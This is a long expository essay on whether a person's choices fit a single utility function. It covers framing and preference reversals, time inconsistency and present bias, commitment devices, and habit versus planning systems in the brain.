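Wanting dinner more in the evening than after breakfast is consistent with having a single utility function. The harder case is a choice that a hungry person makes for a later time, when the hunger will have passed.

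The economist George Loewenstein argued that people in a "cold" state, such as calm or fullness, underestimate how strongly hunger, pain or craving will affect what they want. People in a "hot" state make the opposite mistake and treat a passing desire as if it would last. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later at a stated time of day. For the same delivery time, people who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack.

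This comparison was between different people, so it shows an average shift rather than two conflicting answers from one person. A forecasting error would also explain it at least as well as a change of goals. A hungry worker might have the same lasting tastes as a full one but wrongly predict how hungry she will be next week, in which case correcting her forecast would change her choice. Captain Ahab, begging his shipmates not to burn his wound, is a different case, because a better forecast of the next hour would not obviously make him want it burned.

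### A banker at work and at home

Economists have tested whether reminding people of a role changes what they do. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked some bank employees about their jobs and others about unrelated matters. Each employee then tossed a coin in private and reported the results, earning money for winning tosses. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but if a group reported far more wins than chance would produce, some of its members had probably cheated. The bankers asked about their jobs cheated more. Maréchal told Inverse that the other bankers showed no signs of significant cheating.

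In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the game with 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 employees of a bank in Asia. The reminder did not significantly increase dishonesty in either bank, so the replication failed, but the samples were not equivalent. The bank in the original study was involved in trading and investment. For the replication, the researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Rahwan and her colleagues suspected that only banks with a sound culture had volunteered. The original effect may be real in some banks, or it may have been a chance result.

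Even a secure result would be weak evidence for separate "role selves". Each employee played under only one condition, so nobody observed the same person's preferences in both roles. The reminder might also have changed beliefs, by making employees think of cheating as normal in their industry. Supporting the idea of a role self would take more than one coin game, because an experimenter would need to find a set of preferences that returns whenever the person takes up the role and that predicts their choices in new tasks.

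### Choice with frames

*(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) gives a general notation for such choices, in which *c*(*A*, *f*) is the option a person picks from the menu *A* in the frame *f*. A frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as which option is the default. Changing the wording of the disease problem changes *f* and leaves *A* alone. Adding a decoy changes *A*, so a successful decoy makes a person's choices incoherent even within one frame.

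An invented person who behaves like many participants in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment has three options. S, the safer bet, is an 80% chance of £12; R, the riskier bet, is a 25% chance of £50; and M is £7 in cash. In the choosing frame, she picks one. In the pricing frame, she states what each is worth to her, and we treat the one she values most as her choice.

| Menu | Choosing frame | Pricing frame |
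|---|---|---|
| S or R | S | R |
| S or M | S | S |
| R or M | M | R |
| S, R or M | S | R |
| A utility function that fits | S = 3, M = 2, R = 1 | R = 3, S = 2, M = 1 |

Each column is coherent. But the first row requires *u*(S) > *u*(R) in one frame and *u*(R) > *u*(S) in the other, and no single function of the three options can satisfy both.

An observer who does not know about the frames could explain her choices by incomplete preferences, with S ranked above M and R unranked against both. M is then the only option with something ranked above it, so she could take either S or R from the full menu, as she does in the table. Indifference does not explain her choices. It could account for her choosing both ways between S and R, and between R and M, but she would then also have to be indifferent between S and M, and she always takes S over M.

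Salant and Rubinstein identify conditions under which a transitive ranking, complete or incomplete, captures choices across frames, meaning that a person picks an option in some frame if and only if nothing else on the menu ranks above it. Some pairs of coherent frames do not meet these conditions. If the pricing frame exactly reversed the choosing frame, M would come second in both, and she would never take it from the full menu. But she would take M over R in one frame and over S in the other, so neither R nor S could rank above M, and the ranking would wrongly predict that she sometimes takes M from the full menu.

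Salant and Rubinstein argue that even when such a ranking exists, economists often still need a model of the frame. In the table, the incomplete ranking narrows the full menu to S or R, but an observer must know the frame to predict which one she takes.

### Are preferences constructed or misreported?

Many psychologists conclude from preference reversals that people often have no preference until they are asked for one, and construct it then. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained how this works for bets. A person setting a price starts from the amount he could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the odds and possible losses. He adjusts too little, so he overprices bets with big prizes. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One student told the experimenters that his prices and choices came from "two different models".

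A second experiment supported this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, students chose the safer bet more often when the riskier one had the larger possible loss, but the size of the loss did not affect the prices they set for the bets. The ratio between the two prizes affected those prices but had almost no correlation with the students' choices (−0.03). This is hard to explain if people use the same set of values for both tasks.

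Other economists think people have stable preferences that some ways of asking distort. Loomes and Pogrebna's data give this view some support, because the values they inferred from repeated choices mostly agreed with people's direct choices. The slider produced higher values for every bet. On this view, the table's choosing column shows the woman's real preferences, and the pricing column shows them with an upward bias that is largest for bets with big prizes.

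*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers a possible source of bias. Its model predicts reversals from the difficulty of comparing each option with the money or time used to value it. In its experiments, people put higher cash values on riskier bets and more delayed payments, even though their direct choices did not show the same preference. There is less support for a simpler idea, that people misprice a bet because they are not thinking of the alternative. When López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, made the other bet easier to remember during pricing, people reversed about as often as before.

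Someone who defends stable preferences has to say which answers are distorted. Some economists treat choices as the best measure of preferences, but choices also depend on how people process the options. The direction of the bias also varies. When O'Donoghue and colleagues compared choices and valuations by the same people, and assumed that preferences and noise followed normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half of the sets and less cautious in the other half. When people compared cash with a lottery, their choices tended to be more cautious if the lottery had two possible outcomes, and their valuations if it had three. The problem extends well beyond these bets. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers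 and found that measured attitudes to risk varied systematically with the procedure.

The two views make different predictions only if the bias follows rules. If an economist can measure the bias on some bets, subtract it, and recover a ranking that predicts the same person's choices between new bets and the prices they put on them, it makes sense to say the person has a preference beneath the bias. If every procedure and type of bet needs its own correction, assuming a stable preference doesn't help predict behaviour. The current evidence suggests something in between. People's choices between simple bets are orderly enough to reveal a ranking, but nobody has found a correction that recovers the same ranking from all the other ways of asking.

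### Putting the context into the outcome

A defender of the single utility function can reply that the outcomes were not the same. Perhaps "200 saved" and "400 dead" feel different, or selling a bet differs from choosing it. If so, describing the outcomes in more detail would make the choices coherent.

Sometimes an apparently inconsistent choice is clearly consistent once the outcomes are described fully. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but declines when it holds only one. He likes apples in both cases, but taking the last one is rude, so it is a different outcome from taking one of two. Anyone who knew he was polite could have predicted that he would decline.

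But the same move works just as well on a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Write A/B for "getting A after turning down B". Her preferences are now

A/B ≻ B/A, B/C ≻ C/B, and C/A ≻ A/C.

These are six different outcomes, each appearing in only one comparison, so the cycle has disappeared. A function that gives 1 to the outcome on the left of each comparison and 0 to the one on the right fits the choices perfectly. Swapping the 1s and 0s would fit the opposite choices equally well. John Broome used this problem against philosophers who think that rationality requires only consistency among preferences. He argued that if they allow every redescription, transitivity forbids nothing. Filipović discusses the same problem in attempts to rescue decision theory from counterexamples, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

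Broome limits the redescriptions by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness passes this test, but the order in which an experimenter asks two questions usually does not. The theorist must then judge which preferences are reasonable, which economists generally hoped to avoid. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) resists Broome's conclusion by arguing that decision theory takes the description of the problem as given, and that checking whether it captures everything relevant to the agent is outside the theory. That may protect the theory, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know whether one utility function describes a real person, because the observer has to choose the description.

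People's reactions to their own inconsistencies set a less demanding limit on how finely to describe the options. If a student really valued "the riskier bet, as sold" and "the riskier bet, as chosen" as two different things, he would have no reason to revise his answers when someone pointed out the conflict. Nine of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed did revise them, though some may have given in to pressure from the experimenter. In a recent experiment with 451 people, participants also tended to regard their choices as mistakes when they violated transitivity or changed because an irrelevant option appeared. But two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students insisted that both answers expressed their true feelings, and for them a finer description may be right.

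Redescribing outcomes to include the frame also does not by itself show that a person is a single agent. If she only ever chooses between options within the same frame, one function *u*(*x*, *f*) makes exactly the same predictions as a separate function *u*_*f*(*x*) for each frame. For example, we can add 100 to every number in the pricing column of the table without changing any choice in it. We therefore cannot tell from these choices whether she is one agent who cares about frames or several agents who take turns. To find out, an observer has to watch her choose which frame or state she will be in, as the woman with the alarm clock does when she puts it where she won't be able to reach it at six.

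## Conflict between a person's present and later choices

The woman with the alarm clock makes a plan in the evening and breaks it at six the next morning, although she has learned nothing new overnight. Economists call this time inconsistency. Most of their explanations begin with discounting, which means giving a benefit or cost less weight because it lies in the future. Only some ways of discounting lead people to break their own plans.

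### Discounting at a constant rate

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it, if everything turns out as she expected. He distinguished two reasons for the weight a person gives a future day. One is the date itself. For example, she might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. The other is how far away the day is, and that weight changes as time passes.

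Suppose a person gives weight *λ*(*s*) to something *s* weeks away, and is dividing her spending between two consecutive weeks. When the nearer week is *s* weeks away, the later week's weight relative to the nearer one's is *λ*(*s* + 1)/*λ*(*s*). After a week has passed, it is *λ*(*s*)/*λ*(*s* − 1). She will keep to her earlier decision if these ratios are equal, so to keep to every plan she needs the same ratio at every distance. If that ratio is *δ* and the present has a weight of 1, then *λ*(*s*) = *δ*^*s*, which economists call exponential discounting.

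For example, suppose she can have a reward worth 100 units of utility now or one worth 120 next week. If *δ* = 0.9, the later reward counts as 108, so she waits. Four weeks earlier, the two rewards would have counted as about 66 and 71, so she would have planned to wait. If *δ* = 0.8, the later reward counts as only 96, so she takes the 100, as she would have planned. As Cheung (2024) illustrates, exponential discounters may be more or less impatient, but their preferences do not change just because time passes.

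Strotz doubted that people naturally discount the future at a constant rate. He supposed that most are "born" overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their rate were constant. He saw splurges and binges as lapses from that training.

### Extra weight on the present

The most widely used model of time inconsistency adds one number to exponential discounting. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict between a person's present and future wishes. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had introduced the same formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. If *u*₀ is utility now and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are utilities in later periods, the person maximises

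*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …).

When *β* is 1, this is exponential discounting. When *β* is less than 1, everything in the future loses the same extra fraction of its weight. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and call the extra preference for immediate rewards present bias.

Take the same two rewards, with *β* = 0.6 and *δ* = 1.

| When she chooses | Value of the 100 | Value of the 120, a week later | Her choice |
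|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the first reward | 60 | 72 | Wait for the 120 |
| When the first reward is available | 100 | 72 | Take the 100 |

Four weeks earlier, both rewards are in the future, so *β* shrinks them equally and does not affect her choice. On the day itself, *β* shrinks only the 120. If *δ* = 1, she will reverse her plan whenever *β* is below 100/120, or about 0.83.

Experiments on animals, and later on people, led psychologists to conclude that discounting roughly follows a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Laibson's simpler formula is called "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates this shape, and he adopted it because it is also easier to work with. *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, an essay on the psychiatrist George Ainslie's website, objects that economists settled on the formula mainly for mathematical convenience.

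The choice of formula affects when people change their minds. If someone weights a reward *s* weeks away by 1/(1 + *s*), she prefers the 120 when the 100 is five weeks away (17.1 against 16.7) but prefers the 100 when it is three weeks away (25 against 24). Her preference reverses while both rewards are still in the future. To bind herself to the 120, she has to act more than four weeks before the 100 is due, whereas someone with the quasi-hyperbolic formula can wait until the last week.

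### A game between successive selves

Strotz described a man who breaks yesterday's plan because "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function". Laibson and other economists model this as a game in which each period has its own self, who controls what the person does in that period and weighs later periods by the formula above. To predict what the person will do, the economist starts with the last self's choice and works backwards.

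Suppose a woman with *β* = 0.6 and *δ* = 1 has three weeks to complete a tax return. Because the paperwork piles up, she loses 10 units of utility if she does it in the first week, 14 in the second and 20 in the third. In the first week, she compares a loss of 10 now with a loss next week that she counts as only 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. If she is naive, meaning that she does not foresee her own change of mind, she puts the return off. In the second week, she compares a loss of 14 now with one she counts as 0.6 × 20 = 12, so she puts it off again and loses 20 in the third week.

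If she is sophisticated, she realises in the first week that she will delay in the second. Her real choice is then between 10 now and 0.6 × 20 = 12 in the third week, so she does the tax return immediately. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that the person will actually follow. She would be happier still if she could force herself to do it in the second week, which counts as only 8.4 today. Strotz called binding oneself in this way precommitment.

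Laibson's consumer precommits by putting money into assets that take time to sell. The owner of such an asset benefits from it for years but loses heavily by trying to get everything out at once. American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets in 1994, and over two-thirds of this was illiquid, including pensions, houses and land. People therefore had many opportunities to bind themselves, but they also buy houses to live in and pensions for the tax relief.

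Calling these successive selves "agents" overstates how different they are. They all have the same *u*, *β* and *δ*, and differ only in which date is the present. They also agree about much of the future. When the woman puts off the tax return in the second week, she still wants every later chore done on the schedule she would have chosen in the first week. An observer who knows *u*, *β* and *δ*, and whether she is naive or sophisticated, can predict her whole sequence of choices without assigning each self its own goals.

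Ainslie's theory treats the competing parties as more independent. It describes a person as a population of interests, such as an interest in sleeping late and an interest in getting work done. Each persists because it sometimes obtains its reward. The interests bargain because a person treats what she does today as evidence of what she will do on similar occasions. If she stays in bed this morning, she has less reason to believe she will get up on other mornings, so she stands to lose more than one hour of work by giving in.

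Suppose she faces the same choice as before, between 100 now and 120 a week later, every four weeks, and believes that she will always choose as she chooses today. She values today's 100 at 100 and the 120 a week later at 72, so if she considered only this pair, she would take the 100. But in each future pair, she values the larger reward at 72 and the smaller at 60. If she considers four pairs together, waiting is worth 288 and giving in is worth 280, so she waits. With only three pairs, she would still give in. Ainslie thought that much of what people call willpower consists of personal rules that tie many choices together in this way. Such rules are fragile, because the person can usually find a reason why today is an exception.

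### Planners and doers

In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that two parts of a person conflict at the same moment, rather than taking turns as in the models so far. A planner cares about the person's whole life, while a doer controls current behaviour and cares only about the present. They compared this to the conflict between a firm's owner and a manager with different interests. The planner can make the doer feel guilty about spending, for instance by keeping accounts, or impose rules that limit how much the doer can spend. Guilt leaves the doer some discretion but makes spending less enjoyable, while rules work badly when circumstances change.

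Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2006) made the dual-self idea more precise. A long-run self lives through every period, and a new short-run self makes the choice in each. Both enjoy the same things in the moment, but only the long-run self cares about what comes later. Before each choice, the long-run self can alter the short-run self's preferences, but this reduces utility, and the reduction is larger the more pleasure the short-run self has to give up. The short-run self acts on the preferences it is given, so the model's predictions are the same as those of a model with a single agent who chooses the best plan after subtracting the utility lost to self-control.

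Schelling's essays on self-command describe a conflict between two selves but don't model either mathematically. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* retells Schelling's 1978 version as a game between the dieter who buys the ice cream and the dieter who eats it at midnight, each with different information and a different utility function. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self can alter the short-run self's preferences, but Schelling's planner can only change the other self's circumstances, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room.

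### One agent who is tempted

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) explained the same behaviour with a single agent. Their agent has preferences over menus as well as the options on them. She may prefer a menu with fewer options, because a tempting option makes her worse off even if she resists it.

Each option *x* has a value *u*(*x*), which reflects what she would choose if she could commit herself in advance, and a temptation value *v*(*x*). The value of a menu *M* is

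*U*(*M*) = max[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* both range over the options in *M*. From a menu, she chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of resisting is the difference between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of what she chooses.

Suppose getting up at six has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, while staying in bed has *u* = 4 and *v* = 3. If getting up is her only option, the menu is worth 10. If she could also stay in bed, she would compare 10 with 4 + 3 = 7 and get up. But the menu would be worth only 10 − 3 = 7, because resisting the temptation to stay in bed lowers its value by 3. She therefore has a reason to put the clock out of reach even though she would have got up anyway.

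If the bed is more tempting, with *v* = 8, she compares 10 with 12 and stays in bed. The menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as if staying in bed were her only option. She would sacrifice up to 6 units of utility to remove the option of staying in bed. In both cases she has one fixed ranking of menus, and her present and later selves don't disagree about which menu is best.

But the formula contains two functions, and one could call *v* the utility function of a second self. In a one-off choice, Fudenberg and Levine's model gives the same numbers if the disutility of self-control is proportional to the short-run pleasure given up. We can then read *u* as the long-run self's valuation and *v* as the short-run self's pleasure multiplied by a constant.

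### How strong present bias is

For years, most experiments on time inconsistency asked people to choose between sums of money on different dates. These are poor tests because a person who receives $50 today need not spend it today, and someone who wants to spend today can borrow. People may also prefer immediate payment because they doubt the experimenter will pay later.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, asked 102 people at Berkeley to schedule tedious work, which consisted of transcribing blurred Greek letters and completing lines in a version of Tetris. In the first week, participants divided the tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week they divided them again, and the experimenters then selected one decision from either week to count. Depending on the decision, each task done in the second week replaced between half a task and one and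 a half tasks in the third. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, however they had divided the work.

Participants assigned about 9% more tasks to the second week when they decided in advance than when they decided on the day. In a companion experiment, they showed almost no present bias when dividing cash payments between dates. People who dislike work now more than work later, but can save and borrow money, would behave this way.

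Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of *β*, which is below 1 when people are present-biased. The estimates came from 28 articles on experiments that let people divide rewards or work between two dates. They estimated an overall average of 0.95, with an average close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. They found modest signs that researchers had selectively reported stronger present bias. All these estimates assume that the utility of one date does not depend on what happens at another, and they warned that people often violate this assumption.

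Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) found stronger effects in a larger survey, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which pooled 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated *β* at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was weaker for effort than for rewards such as food.

The *β* of 0.6 in the earlier example is therefore lower than the average. With a *β* of 0.938, the 120 next week counts as about 113, so the person waits as planned. With a *β* of 0.750, it counts as 90, so she reverses her plan, though the top of the confidence interval is just high enough for her to keep to it.

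The contrast with money may also depend on who takes part. In an earlier experiment, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both food and money. Participants moved 4.2% more food and 7% more money to the sooner date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance. The researchers suggest that other experiments may have missed present bias for money because their participants had higher incomes and fewer problems with self-control.

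Most experiments may also underestimate present bias because they carry out only one of many decisions, which makes the consequence of each decision uncertain. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then just before the work. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of a decision was certain.

Not all reversals come from present bias. Augenblick and colleagues note that in an earlier study of hypothetical payments in the Philippines, about 47% of participants were inconsistent over time, but only about 60% of those inconsistencies favoured the present. Some of the other inconsistent participants may become more patient as a reward approaches, but random answers would also produce reversals in both directions.

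### Whether people pay to bind themselves

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with clients of the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in Mindanao in the Philippines. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and the bank offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Clients who opened the account set either a date or a savings target, and could not withdraw money before reaching it except in an emergency, such as a medical one. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so a client who expected to follow her own plans gained nothing from the restriction.

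Of the 710 people offered an account, 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings in the whole group assigned to receive the offer had risen by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were significantly more likely to accept the offer. The relationship was similar for men but not statistically significant.

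Ashraf and colleagues argue that this helps to explain the survey answers. People might say they are more patient about the future because they find it uncertain or answer carelessly, but neither reason would make them want a restricted account. But the account could have appealed to clients for other reasons. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that setting a named goal may have encouraged saving. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* suggests that people also valued sole control of the account. A woman might want a restricted account to keep her savings from her husband, even if her own present and later choices don't conflict.

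Demand for commitment is often weak. In the Philippines, 140 clients chose a date and only 62 chose a target amount, although the target gave them a stronger incentive to keep depositing. Only two arranged automatic transfers. At Berkeley, Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a way to make their advance decisions more likely to count than their later ones. When the offer was free, 59% accepted, and they tended to be the people who had shown present bias in the work tasks. But participants were not generally willing to pay for it.

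Strotz had expected commitment to be uncommon, because people also value the freedom to respond to changes in their tastes and opportunities. A person may therefore refuse to bind herself even when her present and later choices seriously conflict. She may also be naive and think she doesn't need to bind herself.

People who do accept commitments often choose badly. Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that would penalise them for going too seldom. About half of those who accepted also accepted a contract that would penalise them for going too often. Hardly anyone could need both, so many were probably confused or agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered. Information that made members more aware of their own time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, although the standard theory predicts an increase.

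In another Philippine experiment, which Anett John published in 2020, bank clients chose their own penalty for missing regular deposits. Of those who signed up, 55% defaulted. John's preferred explanation is that they expected to be tempted but underestimated how much, so they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour.

### One tempted agent or two selves

Someone who pays to remove an option may be a present-biased person restraining her later self or a single agent avoiding temptation. Ashraf and colleagues say that their results support either model. The models make different predictions about whether she would pay to remove an option that she expects to resist. A sophisticated person in Laibson's model would not, because an option her later self will not take does no harm. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would, because resisting is unpleasant.

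Séverine Toussaert (2018) tested this by giving people a tedious task and the chance to read a story while they worked. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available even though they expected to resist it. Toussaert used a random draw to decide whose preferences to follow, so some of these people had the story available anyway, and nearly all of them resisted. This is evidence that resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, which the model of successive selves leaves out. But it doesn't settle whether a person is one agent or two, because Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self would also give something up to avoid having to resist.

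Another way to look for a second agent is to ask the person what she wants for tomorrow while she is giving in today. At six in the morning, the woman in bed could decide whether to set the alarm for the next day. If she has present bias, she wants to sleep now but still wants to get up tomorrow. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would also want the alarm set and the clock out of reach. But if the wish to sleep belongs to a second agent with lasting goals of its own, that agent should also want to sleep tomorrow, and might hide the clock from the agent that plans in the evening.

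Everyday lapses mostly resemble present bias. Strotz noticed that resolutions often begin with "starting next", and that people plan to give up smoking after the weekend. The United States Army offered volunteers leave that began on the day they enlisted, which he thought appealed to people who wanted the army's discipline, but only later. Someone smoking a "last" cigarette usually still agrees with the plan to smoke none after it.

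Schrage's looser test, in which a self exists to the extent that it can "bind" the others, is too broad because overriding a plan requires only a strong enough impulse. Schrage counts a midnight self as real because it overrides the morning's commitment, but by the same test a sneeze that interrupts a speech would also be a self.

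## Several valuation systems in one brain

A habit is a better candidate for a rival self than a reflex such as a sneeze, which can interrupt a speech without valuing anything. The brain learns habits from rewards, and a strong habit can lead a person to do something she no longer has any reason to do. Psychologists and neuroscientists have therefore looked for systems in the brain that value the same action differently at the same moment.

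### Habits and plans

A man buys a cheese roll from the same kiosk every morning on his way to work. One evening he eats a cheese roll at a party, spends the night being sick, and can't bear the thought of another. The next morning he stops at the kiosk anyway and has his money out before he remembers.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards, explain this with two methods of valuing an action. The habitual method, which they call model-free, stores one number for each action in each situation. The number, *Q*, estimates the reward that will follow. Each time the man buys a roll and gets a reward *r*, the number moves part of the way towards *r*:

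new *Q* = *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*),

where *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The number contains no record of what the reward was.

The planning method, which they call model-based, stores which outcomes each action leads to and how good each outcome is at present. It combines the two only when the man has to choose:

*Q*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*),

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and *u*(*o*) is the current value of that outcome.

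Suppose a roll used to be worth 10 to him and is now worth −5, a change psychologists call devaluation. The planning method values a visit to the kiosk at −5 straight away. The habitual method still values it at 10, because he has bought nothing there since he fell ill. If *α* is 0.1, eating one more roll would lower the habitual value to 8.5, and it would take 11 rolls to bring it below zero.

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they had eaten the same food away from the lever. When the rats could press again, without getting food, they pressed less than rats that had not been made to dislike the food. Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing even after they had been made to dislike it. Habits like this have been harder to create in people, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported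 five failed attempts.

This kind of conflict is weak evidence for two sets of goals. The man's two methods learned from the same rewards, and they conflict because one is out of date. If he kept eating the rolls, the conflict would eventually end.

A brain might keep the habitual method because looking up a stored value takes less work than planning. The habitual method can also help when a plan fails. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared simulated learners in a maze whose barriers moved. Model-free learners often failed when the new route led away from the goal. Planners generally found better routes, but their map was wrong after a barrier moved, and they had no stored values to fall back on.

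Rats and people in the same kind of maze behaved most like a third type of learner, which stores a "successor representation", a record of which places tend to follow each place. Such a learner can revalue a route when the goal changes, but it adjusts more slowly than a planner when it learns that a path is blocked. The division into habit and planning is therefore a simplification, and there may be no clear boundary between the systems.

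### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task to separate the two methods in people. In a typical version, a participant first chooses left or right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, while right does the reverse. On either screen she chooses again and either wins a reward or gets nothing. The chances of winning change gradually, so she has to keep learning.

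Suppose she goes left, happens to reach the blue screen, and wins. If every action starts with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, her winning choice on the blue screen now has a value of 0.75. A planner weights the best value on each screen by the chance of reaching that screen, so left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The planner goes right next time, because right usually leads to blue. A model-free learner that gives her first choice full credit for the win raises left to 0.75, leaves right at 0.5, and goes left again.

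| What happened after the first choice | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Tends to repeat it | Tends to repeat it |
| Usual screen, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Unusual screen, win | Tends to repeat it | Tends to switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat it |

Daw and colleagues found both patterns in people's choices. They also scanned the participants' brains. They expected the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to carry a purely model-free signal of how far each reward differed from expectation. Instead, the signal reflected both methods, in the same proportions that best explained the choices. This makes it harder to assign each method to a separate brain region.

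Later work has also raised doubts about the behavioural evidence. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task gave people no incentive to plan, so participants who didn't plan may just have been saving effort. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* shows that changing the task's structure alters what each method predicts, so the table doesn't apply to every version.

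A more serious problem is that participants may not have understood the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare explained the whole task through a story about magic carpets and found that people then mostly planned. According to *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, this suggests that much of the apparent habit in the task comes from people planning with a mistaken idea of how it works. For example, someone who thinks going left is lucky will go left again after a win on either screen.

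Planning can also look like habit if a person plans in sequences of actions. She might treat "left, then the top button" as a single action and repeat the whole sequence after it earns a reward. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports two experiments designed to distinguish this from model-free learning, and finds signs of both. So people probably have some model-free learning, but the two-step task alone is a poor measure of how much.

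### Rewards now and rewards later

Present bias offers a more direct route to two sets of goals. Dividing Laibson's formula for it by *β*, the extra discount on everything in the future, changes no choices and gives

(1/*β* − 1)*u*₀ + (*u*₀ + *δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …).

The first term could represent an impatient system that values only the present, and the bracket a patient system that discounts at a constant rate. With *β* = 0.6 and *δ* = 1, the impatient system values a reward of 100 now at about 67 and the patient system values it at 100, for a total of about 167. Only the patient system values a reward of 120 next week, and it values it at 120, so the person takes the 100. The same sum also describes a single agent with present bias, so the person's choices can't show which description is correct.

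Samuel McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen (2004) scanned the brains of people choosing between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. The ventral striatum and other regions closely connected to the brain's dopamine system were more active when one payment was immediate. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose the later payment. McClure and colleagues concluded that two systems compete, much like the planner and the doer in Thaler and Shefrin's model.

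Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) disputed this. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued a delayed payment, and found that activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex tracked the estimate. An impatient system should have responded less to delayed payments than the person's choices implied, but these regions did not. McClure's regions may have been more active for immediate payments just because people valued those payments more.

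Kable and Glimcher make the stronger case about those regions. Their result does not rule out separate valuation systems elsewhere in the brain, because the sum of two systems' values would track a person's choices as well as one system's values would. A scanner also averages over very large numbers of neurons, so it could fail to distinguish two adjacent populations.

### A common scale of value

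Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, standing midway between food and water, would stay there. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Ethan Richman and colleagues gave hungry, thirsty mice a free choice between food and water. The mice took one kind of reward several times in a row, then switched to the other at partly random times.

Many neuroscientists think the brain compares options as different as food and water, or money and company, by converting them into a common currency, a single scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* traces this expectation to economics. If people choose as though they had one scale of value, and choices come from the nervous system, then something in the nervous system ought to represent that value. Researchers have looked for this representation mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex,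 just above the eyes.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) gave monkeys choices between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey takes one drop of the first juice as readily as three drops of the second, a common currency must assign both offers the same value. The firing rates of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked these values. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reports that other neurons there respond to the reward associated with a smell, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of the juice. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review, reports that activity in a neighbouring area in people tracks the rate at which they trade money for the sight of attractive faces, but it also questions whether a common currency exists.

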